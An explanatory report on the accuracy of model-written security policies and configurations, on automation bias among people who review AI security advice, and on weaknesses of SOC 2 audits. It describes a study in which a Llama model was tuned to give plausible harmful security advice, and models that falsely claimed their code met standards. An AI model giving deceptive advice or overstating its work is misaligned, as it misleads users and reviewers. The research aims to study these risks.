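In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked two of the strongest recent models to write Cedar policies for 375 requirements, each combining several rules, with one attempt per requirement. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid code for 97.9% of the requirements and Claude Opus 5 for all of them, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's were fully correct.

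One of their examples shows how a model can include every part of a requirement and still get it wrong. A company allows its finance managers to make payments during business hours only. Each payment must also be for an approved invoice, except when the manager sends the request from the corporate network. A natural way to write this is one rule for approved invoices during business hours and a second rule for the corporate network. Cedar allows a request if *either* rule permits it, so the policy means:

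(business hours AND approved invoice) OR corporate network

The requirement was:

business hours AND (approved invoice OR corporate network)

Under the first version, a manager in the office can pay an unapproved invoice at midnight, because the exception lifts both restrictions instead of only the intended one. A reviewer who checks the code against the requirement phrase by phrase will find every phrase there and could miss the error.

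A policy counted as "fully correct" only if it passed every formal check for its requirement. Some checks tested what the policy must refuse, and others tested what it must allow. On average, GPT-6 Astra's policies passed 71% of the checks for a requirement and Claude Opus 5's passed 73%. Software also generated the checks, so a few of the failures may be due to faulty checks or reasonable readings of an unclear sentence.

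In *AutoCedar*, the same research group (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reported a higher success rate on another set of requirements. They gave GPT-6-Luna 200 written requirements and the vocabulary of users, actions and resources that the policy should use, then compared its policies with reference policies that a conventional program had compiled. In 132 cases (66%), the two policies allowed the same requests.

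The results were much worse when the model had to invent the vocabulary itself. Vatsa and colleagues used a set of healthcare requirements to derive 208 access requests with known answers. GPT-6-Luna's vocabulary could express 189 of them, but its policy decided only 51 of those correctly. The model had used generic resources and broad actions, which lost distinctions the requirements depended on.

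A smaller example from the same paper closely resembles the nurse rule. A musician wants the members of her band to be able to download her new album. If the vocabulary only gives each user a role, such as "band member", then a member of any band can download it. The vocabulary needs to link the album to a band and the band to its members. No later check against that vocabulary would reveal the mistake, so someone has to notice it before the model writes the policy. The hospital therefore needs to decide how its systems will record assignments before it asks for any code.

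Ambiguous English causes some of these errors, but clear English does not remove them all. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked models to explain 587 access policies for Amazon's cloud and then, in a fresh session, to rebuild each policy from the explanation. Models that reason step by step before answering produced a policy equivalent to the original in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the model. When the same models explained the rebuilt policies, the new explanations were between 90.7% and 96.0% similar to the old ones. A model's plain-English summary is therefore a poor way to check a policy, because two policies that allow different requests can have nearly the same summary.

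Models can also write policies from existing software. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do this using the code, comments and documentation of 228 public projects. After automatic repairs, at least 99% of the policies were valid. The researchers then had two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, write test requests from the same material, and checked how often the policies gave the expected answer.

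| Policy language | Agreement with the tests | Test cases that depended on many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2% to 99.6% | Under 3% on more than three |
| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% | 36.6% on six or more |
| Rego | 76.3% to 80.2% | 35.8% on six or more |

OpenFGA is a language for granting access based on relationships, such as owning a document. Most of the OpenFGA test cases depended on one condition or none, which probably explains the high agreement. The nurse rule has four conditions, and a real hospital policy with shifts, transfers and emergencies would have many more.

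These agreement rates are estimates, partly because some of the tests were wrong. Two people reviewed a sample and accepted 91.5% of the Rego tests and 93.1% of the Cedar tests. The system also rechecked tests that had disagreed with a policy and corrected some of them, but it did not check tests that had agreed as closely, which would tend to raise the rates.

### Settings that do nothing

Configuration files can contain lines that look like controls but have no effect. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, asked seven models to turn written password policies into `pwquality.conf`, a file that sets rules for new passwords on Linux computers. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek, Gemini, Llama 3, Cohere and Bloom. Each wrote five files per policy, and the researchers compared the settings with those in a file they had written by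 hand.

Suppose a model produced this file:

```
minlen = 14
difok = 2
check_breached = 1
```

The first line sets a minimum length of 14, and the second requires at least two characters that were not in the old password. The third uses a setting that does not exist, though it looks like a ban on passwords leaked in a breach. Vaidya and colleagues found that Linux ignores invented settings of this kind and applies the rest of the file, and they left those lines out of their accuracy scores. But a reviewer who reads the third line may wrongly record that the organisation blocks leaked passwords.

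Invalid values for real settings are worse. If the model had written `minlen = fourteen`, the next attempt to change a password would have failed with an error. After that, Linux would have used its defaults for the entire file, ignoring even the valid `difok` line. Cohere left out equals signs in three of its five files for one policy, which was equally damaging because Linux would have enforced none of the settings in those files.

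Bloom returned only blank files, which gave it a perfect score for consistency. It also scored well for accuracy, because a blank file leaves every setting at its default and the defaults were often right. These scores are misleading, like the accuracy figures for mappings.

Giving the models a link to the official documentation raised accuracy only for o3-mini. The researchers did not report whether the models opened the link, so this is weak evidence that retrieval doesn't help.

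### Databases, servers and cloud services

Because benchmarks list specific settings, researchers can count what a model leaves out. In *The Dual-Edged Sword*, a 2025 conference paper, Debono and Sare asked four chatbots how to set up two databases securely in line with the CIS benchmarks. For MySQL, GPT-4 mentioned 31 of the 76 recommendations, GPT-3.5 mentioned 20, Microsoft Copilot 16 and Gemini 11. An engineer who followed GPT-4's answers would have skipped 45 recommendations without seeing any error in the answers.

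Follow-up questions raised GPT-4's total to 58 and GPT-3.5's to 57. But Debono and Sare built those questions from keywords in the recommendations the models had missed. An engineer would have to read the benchmark before asking them, and would then need the model less. Even with the extra questions, neither model's file permissions matched any of the nine recommendations on that subject. When the researchers uploaded the benchmark, GPT-4 covered 57 recommendations without follow-up questions, including five of the nine on file permissions. MongoDB had only 23 recommendations, and both models covered all of them after follow-up questions.

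These models are old, and the researchers scored only whether an answer mentioned a recommendation. They did not test the answers by configuring a database with them.

Engineers often set up cloud services with infrastructure as code, where they describe the servers, networks and storage they want in a text file and a program creates them. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 458 such tasks to 11 models, in versions dated between July 2024 and December 2025. The models wrote files for Terraform, a common infrastructure-as-code tool, and had up to five attempts to fix errors that a validator reported. The researchers then used a program called Checkov to scan the files for insecure settings.

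With enough retries, the better models produced valid files for 80% to 90% of even the complex tasks. Checkov still found roughly 5 to 15 violations per file. About 70% of these were informational or low in severity, about 30% were medium or high, and none were critical.

Newer models did not produce fewer violations. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, had 3,925, while CodeLlama, a much older and smaller model, had 2,227. The lower count does not mean that CodeLlama wrote safer files, because GPT-5-mini created more components, and each one added settings for Checkov to check. GPT-5-mini also matched the users' requests better. Hase and colleagues used Checkov's default rules, which ignore what a system is for, and did not investigate how dangerous the violations were. They also reported no Checkov results for the reference files that came with the tasks, so it isn't clear how many violations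 a good answer would have had.

Listing the security requirements in the prompt helps some models a great deal. In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. All are now more than a year old. The models wrote Ansible roles, which are reusable sets of instructions for configuring a server.

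The first prompt asked for a role to install Tomcat, a web server, and did not mention security. All 16 roles had security weaknesses. None used Ansible's encrypted storage for passwords, six set no file permissions, and six contained syntax errors. The researchers also asked each model whether its code followed any recognised standards. The seven models that named relevant standards averaged 0.599 out of 1 for security, slightly below the 0.618 average of the six that named none. The other three named irrelevant standards, such as a Python style guide. So a model's claim that its code follows a standard is no evidence that it does.

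The second prompt listed the required settings one by one, with 21 CIS controls for Tomcat and seven for MongoDB. Only four of the 16 models then met the researchers' constraints, which included code without syntax errors. The researchers installed the results and scanned them with CIS's own assessment tool:

| Model | Tomcat controls passed | MongoDB controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
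| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |

Konala and colleagues describe all four models as generating compliant code, but Gemini's Tomcat server failed most of the controls spelled out in the prompt. Three of the four models did better with seven controls than with 21, which suggests that long lists of requirements make the task harder. Scores on a popular programming test did not predict success. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on that test of the models tested, but failed here with incomplete code and syntax errors.

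### Are people any better?

People also write a lot of insecure configuration. Konala and colleagues examined 119 public Ansible roles for Tomcat, which they describe as human-written, and found that 113 lacked the configuration templates where the CIS controls belong. The best of the other six met 23.8% of the controls. For MongoDB, 118 of 127 roles lacked the templates, and the best of the other nine met 42.9%.

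The paper presents Claude Opus 4's results as a fourfold improvement over people, but the model's prompt listed every control, and nothing indicates that the volunteers who published the roles were trying to meet the CIS benchmark. When the models had no security instructions either, only one of the 16 beat the average security score of the whole set of Tomcat roles, and only one, a different model, beat the average for overall quality. The study therefore shows that a capable model with a detailed list of requirements can do better than a public template, but not that it would do better than an engineer with the same list.

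Excessive permissions are also common. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 applications that run on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. In 184 applications (23.3%), the developers used a wildcard in the permissions. For example, `s3:*` grants every action on Amazon's S3 storage service, including deletion, to code that may only need to read one file. In 630 applications (79.8%), the developers used a wildcard for the resources the code could reach, though some of these wildcards were fairly narrow, such as one covering all tables whose names begin with "app-".

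Yeboah-Duako and Datta drew these applications from public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars, used one particular development tool and kept their permissions in the project's files. They analysed each application's code to estimate which permissions it needed, but this analysis can miss some uses. The result describes open-source projects reasonably well but may not apply to a hospital whose security team reviews every change.

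Mostofa and colleagues found that 52.7% of 15,131 Rego policies from public projects failed OPA's own validity check, while 55.7% of Cedar policy statements and 40.6% of OpenFGA models failed their respective checks. Many of these may still work where their developers use them. In one widely used monitoring product, four OpenFGA files failed only because a small accompanying file was missing, and the researchers made them valid by adding it. The policies written by language models also had an advantage, because the system repaired them until they passed the check or it ran out of attempts, while the researchers checked the developers' files as they found them.

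It is also unclear how much of this code people wrote without AI help. Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected their projects in October 2025, and Mostofa and colleagues collected theirs in June 2026. Many developers were already using AI tools by then, so some of the mistakes in the human baseline may have come from a model.

These figures are a good reason to doubt that templates from the internet are a safe alternative to a model's draft, or that controls were sound before people used models to write them. They cannot establish whether a model makes more mistakes than the person it replaces. To find out, researchers would have to give engineers and models the same requirement and documents, then test both sets of code with the same requests.

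## Do practitioners notice when a model's security advice is wrong?

People tend to notice bad security advice on subjects they understand and to follow it on subjects they don't, sometimes even when they doubt it. The evidence comes mostly from students, members of the public and analysts who sort security alerts. None of the studies below tested whether compliance staff or auditors notice errors in a drafted control, so any answer for those groups is an inference.

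### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking. One of the two kinds of error it leads to is the commission error, which is acting on the aid's wrong advice. For example, a compliance officer makes a commission error by copying a model's invented 90-day deadline for access reviews into their hospital's policy.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not mention it. For example, the officer approves a tidy draft that doesn't say when access ends, but might have thought of nurses who change wards if they had started from a blank page.

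Researchers studied over-reliance on automation long before language models. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military traced it to the way people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues of studies of automated aids, mainly software that advises clinicians. That review found that incorrect advice led users to act on it (commission errors), and that how the advice was presented and how much effort it took to verify both contributed. Both factors are likely to be a problem with a model's draft control, because it reads smoothly and checking it means finding the relevant clause in the framework.

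The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A compliance tool that requires one click to approve a suggestion but a written explanation to reject it would create the same imbalance in effort.

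### A chatbot that gave harmful advice

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice harmful security advice while acting on it. They recruited 15 people who knew Windows but were not cybersecurity professionals. Four were students, four had software jobs, four had other jobs, including a nurse and a cashier, and three were unemployed. All but two were 30 or younger.

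The researchers asked participants to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot trained to give cybersecurity advice, and told them the purpose was to evaluate the chatbot. Each participant then completed five tasks on a virtual Windows machine, configuring its passwords, firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock.

For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 the researchers had tuned to give sound advice. For the last two, they secretly switched to a version tuned to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. They varied the order of the tasks so that each one was among the last two for some participants.

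Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of the 30 harmful tasks. The paper also states that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks. Either count is more than half of the tasks.

Lit and colleagues did not report how often people followed the advice on each subject, but they did report how many trusted the chatbot:

| Subject | Harmful advice | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
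|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Participants trusted the harmful chatbot on 11 of 28 tasks and the sound one on 34 of 42, so they did notice a difference. The researchers classified trust using each participant's rating from one to five. When a participant gave a three, the researchers used what that person had said and done to decide whether to count it as trust, so the counts partly reflect behaviour.

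Distrust did not always stop participants from following the advice. Five participants with low trust ratings disregarded it, but four others with low ratings completed the task. One said, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions", and added that they had little confidence in the result. Another disliked AI and said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely, but still opened the two firewall ports.

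Other participants resisted the chatbot's advice. One refused to create a three-letter password. Another asked the chatbot to justify its password advice and got no good reason, but still chose a password made from the names of a person and a pet. Several looked for innocent explanations for the bad advice, including one who thought the chatbot was putting convenience ahead of security. No participant reported suspecting deception.

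This is a problem for rules that rely on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. The participant with the firewall knew the advice was in doubt but had nothing else to rely on.

### What made the advice convincing

Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered most. Participants needed no training to reject the advice on screen locks, because most people can picture a stranger reading an unlocked laptop. Far fewer people know what a firewall port does. Running several antivirus programs sounds like a sensible extra layer of defence, and the participants who objected had already learned that the programs can conflict.

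Password advice was an exception. Lit and colleagues expected people to easily spot that the chatbot was wrong to call long passwords outdated, but some accepted it. The researchers suggest that these people were used to different rules on every website and took this for another change. Compliance staff could make the same mistake because standards do change. NIST has dropped its old advice on mixing character types, so a claim that it has dropped something else would not sound strange.

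Participants also judged the advice by the quality of the directions that came with it. One person's trust rating rose from two to three during the screen lock task, apparently because the chatbot had correctly described where to find the setting it recommended disabling. Another participant typed correct firewall directions into the wrong program, found that they didn't work, and lost all trust in the chatbot. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that a drafted control cites the correct clause number, or that its code loads without errors, might become more confident about the parts that are harder to check.

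The study had only 15 participants, so these explanations come from comments and activity logs rather than a statistical test. Participants were probably also more compliant than they would be at work, because they had no internet access, no colleague to ask, and written instructions to finish each task "based on the advice of" the chatbot. No group worked without a chatbot, so the study cannot show how many people would have made the same mistakes unaided.

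However, the tuned advice was much cruder than the errors a compliance officer would face, so the sound chatbot's accidental mistakes are a better comparison. Some participants received advice that they could use two antivirus programs if one only ran manual scans, and none of them questioned it. The chatbot's advice also included screen lock delays of 30 minutes or more. One participant called a 45-minute delay absurd and ignored it, while another saw that 30 minutes was "a bit of a risk" but noted that it was the chatbot's general recommendation.

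### Security professionals

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes the design of an experiment that could fill some of these gaps. The experiment is about threat validation, which means deciding whether a threat could really happen to a system. Participants receive two descriptions of software tasks, each with a list of threats, half of them real and half bogus. One bogus threat is that an attacker without special privileges could submit code to a project on GitHub. GitHub's branch protection rules prevent this, although the threat sounds alarming.

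One group gets advice from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), a second gets a diagram of how data moves through the system, a third gets both, and a fourth gets neither. The researchers expected people who trusted the model's first answer to accept more bogus threats.

Mbaka and Tuma tried the design on 41 master's students to improve it before testing professionals. Their publication is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before collecting the main data, so it contains no results for professionals. The design would suit a study of drafted controls well because it has known right answers and a group that works without the model.

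*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports what security professionals worry about, based on interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations. The interviewees worked in security operations centres (SOCs, unrelated to SOC 2 reports), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. They included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them, and all had used language models.

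The researchers asked the interviewees to rate five risks, including hallucination and data leaks, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. Analysts have traditionally complained about false alarms, but with language models the interviewees were more afraid that a colleague would accept a wrong answer and miss a real attack. One manager expected over-reliance to grow gradually, as people who had found the model reliable skipped more and more reviews until it was making decisions that nobody had approved.

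A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output themselves. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, habit, inexperience, explanations that sounded logical even when they were wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility for shared decisions. Some said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought that models were most useful to junior staff. If both groups are right, the junior staff who benefit most from models cannot reliably spot their errors.

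One analyst also feared that staff would lose the skill to work without a model. A medical study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides some support for this. Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it.

Interviews cannot measure how often any of this happens. People may claim to check more than they do, and Thurner and colleagues had themselves put over-reliance on the list of risks, which may have made it more prominent. But measurements support the fear of missed attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a test of automated alert handling, a language model closed about 90% of the false alarms. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown evidence of an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected disappeared from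 the analysts' queue. An analyst who saw only that queue could not have noticed the error.

### What analysts did with a model's drafts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's draft reports with the reports that analysts filed. Two of the researchers worked for 14 months as analysts in a university's security operations centre, where they built an assistant that investigates alerts and drafts reports on them. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 alerts. The assistant mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a model small enough to run on a single machine in the centre.

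The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 reports (91%). But they kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%), so they were not simply approving the drafts. The assistant had labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which is triggered by a service that makes devices reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections on a campus network, but the model lacked this information.

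Almost all the corrections made the assistant's reports less severe. Analysts deleted the recommended action from 34 reports and never added one of their own. In all seven cases where the two verdicts directly conflicted, the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts.

The analysts may well have been right to overrule the model each time, because most alerts are benign, but Banstola and colleagues did not check the verdicts independently. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced analysts will overrule a model that raises too many alarms, but it provides no evidence that they would catch one that misses an attack, the error that Thurner and colleagues' interviewees feared.

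In 26 reports, the analysts also removed the assistant's statement of uncertainty. This was often reasonable, since they had settled the question from local knowledge. But readers of the final report cannot tell that the draft was uncertain, or why. If compliance staff edit drafts in the same way, an auditor could receive a confident description of a control without knowing that the draft had contained a warning about a gap in the evidence.

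At first, the analysts used the assistant on only three alerts in about four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers attached screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, which the text-only model could not have made up. The analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports.

A model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a genuine source. One alert linked to a real page about a piece of malware, as background. The assistant looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the computer in question, when nothing connected the two. In this case, the analyst rejected the verdict. A draft control would contain the same kind of error if it cited a real clause for something the clause doesn't require.

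People notice errors more easily when something stops working. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months with 18 security staff at a multinational company. They built a tool that wrote searches for the company's security logs, but the first version could not read the alert under investigation and filled in generic or invented values. Analysts complained, and they used the tool more after the researchers added a box for log data and examples from the analysts' own work. An invented deadline in a policy is harder to notice because it causes no visible failure, whereas a search for an invented user returns nothing useful within seconds.

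Other studies of how analysts use models are also fairly reassuring. Banstola and colleagues summarise two of them. In the first, Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months, and found that the analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and kept the decisions for themselves. In the second, an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, while having analysts and the model work together could reduce effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent. However, readers may be less likely to ask what is missing from a polished summary.

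### Two early studies of programmers

Two studies from 2022 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether people write less secure code with a model's help. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. Half received suggestions from an early OpenAI model as they typed. The researchers then searched all the code by hand for security bugs.

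Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe bugs per line could be more than 10% higher than the other group's. They could rule this out at the usual level of statistical significance for code that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for code that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The assisted group's average rate was lower on both measures. They concluded that the effect on security was small, but their claim that language models "do not introduce new security risks" is too broad for a study of one assignment in one programming language.

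*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who did not. Those with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five short tasks analysed, which included encrypting a message and adding a record to a database. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. Two thirds of all participants were undergraduates.

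Perry and colleagues point out that Sandoval and colleagues used a weaker model and tested only C. The Perry study's own C task gave mixed results, so the two studies do not really conflict on that language. Their tasks also carried different risks. The other tasks in the Perry study each had a well-known trap, such as a database command that lets an attacker insert instructions, and a programmer who did not know about the trap could accept a working but unsafe answer. In the Sandoval study's C program, most mistakes involved handling memory, which students often got wrong even without a model's help.

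The studies also measured security differently. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line, while Perry and colleagues classified whole solutions as secure or not. Both studies had small samples, particularly the Perry study's group of 14 people who worked without an assistant.

The studies agree more closely on whether people notice a bad suggestion. In *Lost at C*, assisted participants wrote 60% of their code themselves and introduced 63% of its bugs, so their own work was about as buggy as the model's. One serious memory bug appeared in the final code of 24 assisted participants, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a model suggestion. Those who accepted the most suggestions with bugs also tended to have the most bugs in their final code. According to an earlier abstract of *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, participants who trusted the assistant less and put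 more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

Both studies used models that are now very old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current assistant suggests unsafe code. The finding on confidence may be less dated. More recent research on office work, which *Trusting the Tool* cites, found that people who got fluent help from a model felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Lit and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they took accurate directions as a sign of good advice. But better models could also justify more trust, and a programmer who accepts every suggestion from a good enough model may do better than one who works alone.

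### From analysts to compliance staff

The study closest to compliance review is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). Its 71 participants audited a generative AI system, rather than security controls, by trying to make it misbehave and recording the failures. An AI agent assessed the system's answers and drafted reports for the participants to review. When the agent flagged a failure, participants chose the same category in 264 of 275 cases (96%) and the same severity rating in 222 (81%). They also often kept the agent's drafts with little change.

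High agreement alone does not prove automation bias, because the agent may have been right. But participants also rated 43% of the answers they assessed with its help as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of those they assessed without it. The agent may have drawn attention to failures that participants would have missed, or led them to exaggerate minor ones. Participants may also have asked for help with the more serious cases.

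Compliance staff have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They know their frameworks better than Lit and colleagues' participants knew firewalls, they can look up the text, and they usually have days instead of minutes. A second person often reviews the work. In ISC2's survey, most security professionals who used AI said they were spending more time checking its output.

Reviewing controls is harder in other ways. An analyst who handles dozens of alerts a week can learn which kinds of answer a model gets wrong, as the university analysts did with the campus connections. A compliance officer may review an access policy once a year and never find out whether it was sound. Banstola and colleagues' analysts were also mostly correcting excessive caution, which is easy to see in a model's answer. A reviewer of controls has to notice what a draft leaves out, and none of these studies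 measured how well people do that with model-written drafts.

Job titles probably don't predict well who will notice an error. A security engineer who would reject a three-letter password might accept a confident but wrong statement about a new regulation, or about how nurses cover for each other at night. Models are also weak on new rules, as Mariyanayagam's tests with the ENISA guidance showed. A reviewer who is also new to the guidance is in much the same position as the participant who doubted the firewall instructions but followed them anyway.

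## Why can an audit pass controls that do not work?

An audit can pass a control that does not work because the auditor examines only a small sample of the evidence, most of which the company supplies. The company also decides which systems the audit covers, and it chooses and pays the auditor. Customers often look at the resulting badge rather than the report. These weaknesses are older than language models, but they matter more now because a company that misses an error in a model's draft may be counting on the auditor to find it.

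### Who decides what the auditor sees

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, runs the SOC 2 scheme. The scheme has five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly). AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explained in the Journal of Accountancy's April 2026 podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that a report may cover any one of these or any combination. Two companies can therefore both advertise a SOC 2 report even though their auditors checked quite different things.

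The company also describes the system and lists its controls. Suppose the firm that hosts the hospital's records includes its main database in the description but leaves out a copy that its analysts use for statistics. An auditor could correctly report that every control on the main database worked, even though the firm's whole staff could read the same records in the copy. A careful auditor might question what the description covers, but has little reason to look for a system that nobody mentioned.

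An auditor who finds many faults also risks losing the client. The best evidence that this distorts results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. When factories chose and paid their auditors, as was usual, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Security audits may differ, but few people ever recheck a SOC 2 auditor's tests, whereas a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions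 again.

Dozens of vendors sell software that collects evidence for SOC 2 audits, and some of them refer customers to accounting firms. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an ethics article from April 2026, lists ways these referral arrangements can compromise an auditor. A firm may get most of its clients from one vendor. It may find that the vendor sells the audit as part of a package and sets the fee, imposes a deadline, or forbids the auditor to criticise the vendor. Some contracts make the auditor pay the vendor for access to the evidence.

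Price adds to the pressure. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* warns of new entrants offering SOC reports "at high discounts", though KPMG competes with them and has an interest in saying so.

### What a small sample misses

An auditor cannot check every occasion on which the records system let somebody open a record. For a control that operates many times a day, a sample of about 25 cases is common. If the control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains no failure is:

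(1 − p)^25

| Share of cases in which the control fails | Chance that 25 cases show no failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |

Checking 25 cases is a reasonable way to find a control that fails often. But if hospital staff open 10,000 records a day, a failure rate of 1% means 100 improper openings a day, and an auditor who checks 25 would probably see none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check 299.

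Random sampling also requires a complete list, and the company usually provides the list. If the hospital gives the auditor a list of departed employees that omits agency nurses, no sample from it will include an agency nurse who still has access.

Auditors often test an automated control with a single case, reasoning that software treats every case alike. This works only if the case they choose would expose an error. The faulty Rego version of the nurse rule, for example, would pass every test that used an assigned nurse.

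### When documents stand in for operation

Suppose a model drafted the hospital's policy, under which nurses may read only the records of patients assigned to them and lose access when a patient moves to another ward. The auditor asks for the policy and receives a clear document with a recent approval date. The auditor then asks how the hospital enforces it. The IT manager sends a screenshot of a settings page showing "role-based access" switched on, and says in an interview that the system restricts nurses to their own patients.

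An auditor can collect a genuine policy, an accurate screenshot and a sincere statement from a manager, all agreeing that access is "role-based", when every nurse can read every record. The roles only separate nurses from receptionists, and none of the evidence shows what happens when a nurse who should not see a record asks for it. If a model also wrote the description of the screenshot, using the policy as its source, the documents will agree even more closely.

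For a Type II SOC 2 report, the auditor must also test how controls operated; a Type I report gives no opinion on this. Even in Type II work, a rushed auditor may rely too much on the client's word, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026). In *SOC Compliance Tools Under Scrutiny* (2026), the accounting firm AAFCPAs similarly complains that companies treat policies and dashboards as evidence of how their controls operate.

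### Buyers and the badge

Most people never see a SOC 2 report. Accountants restrict it to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so companies show a badge on their websites instead. Pawlicki objects to these badges because SOC 2 is not a certification. The report contains an accountant's opinion on particular controls, and it can list tests that failed. The badge leaves out any failed tests, as well as the report's scope and dates.

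A buyer's purchasing department may have little reason to read a vendor's SOC 2 report closely. Reading a long report takes hours, and having one on file will usually satisfy the buyer's own auditor. In Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, lawyers advise companies to interpret SOC 2 reports rather than simply collect them, which suggests that many just collect them. It is hard to find out how many, because few buyers would admit it.

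### Evidence from before language models

An audit sometimes passes controls that do not work because the standard itself is flawed. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three US security standards, covering federal tax data, payment cards and the electric grid. They looked for problems that could remain in an organisation that followed each standard exactly, and found 148 of varying severity. Compliance experts who worked with the standards assessed 49 of these. They confirmed that 36 were present in their own organisations and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

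The experts reviewed only a third of the issues, and an organisation that does more than a standard's text requires would avoid some of them. But the experts confirmed that organisations commonly use standards as literal checklists. A model that reproduces a clause perfectly would also reproduce its gaps, and an auditor who checks the control against the same clause would have no reason to object.

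Online shops that accept cards often have to pass a scan by an approved company, which probes the website from outside. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a test shop, called BuggyCart, in which they could switch 35 security faults on and off, and hired scanning services to examine it. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the card industry's scanning guidelines, and shops with major faults could still get certificates.

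The researchers then checked 1,203 real online shops with a simpler scanner and found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them. This is especially worrying because a scan examines the running website rather than documents describing it. One possible explanation is that shops choose and pay their scanning company, so a strict company would probably lose business to a lenient one. Rahaman and colleagues did not test that explanation, and some scanners may simply have been poor at finding faults.

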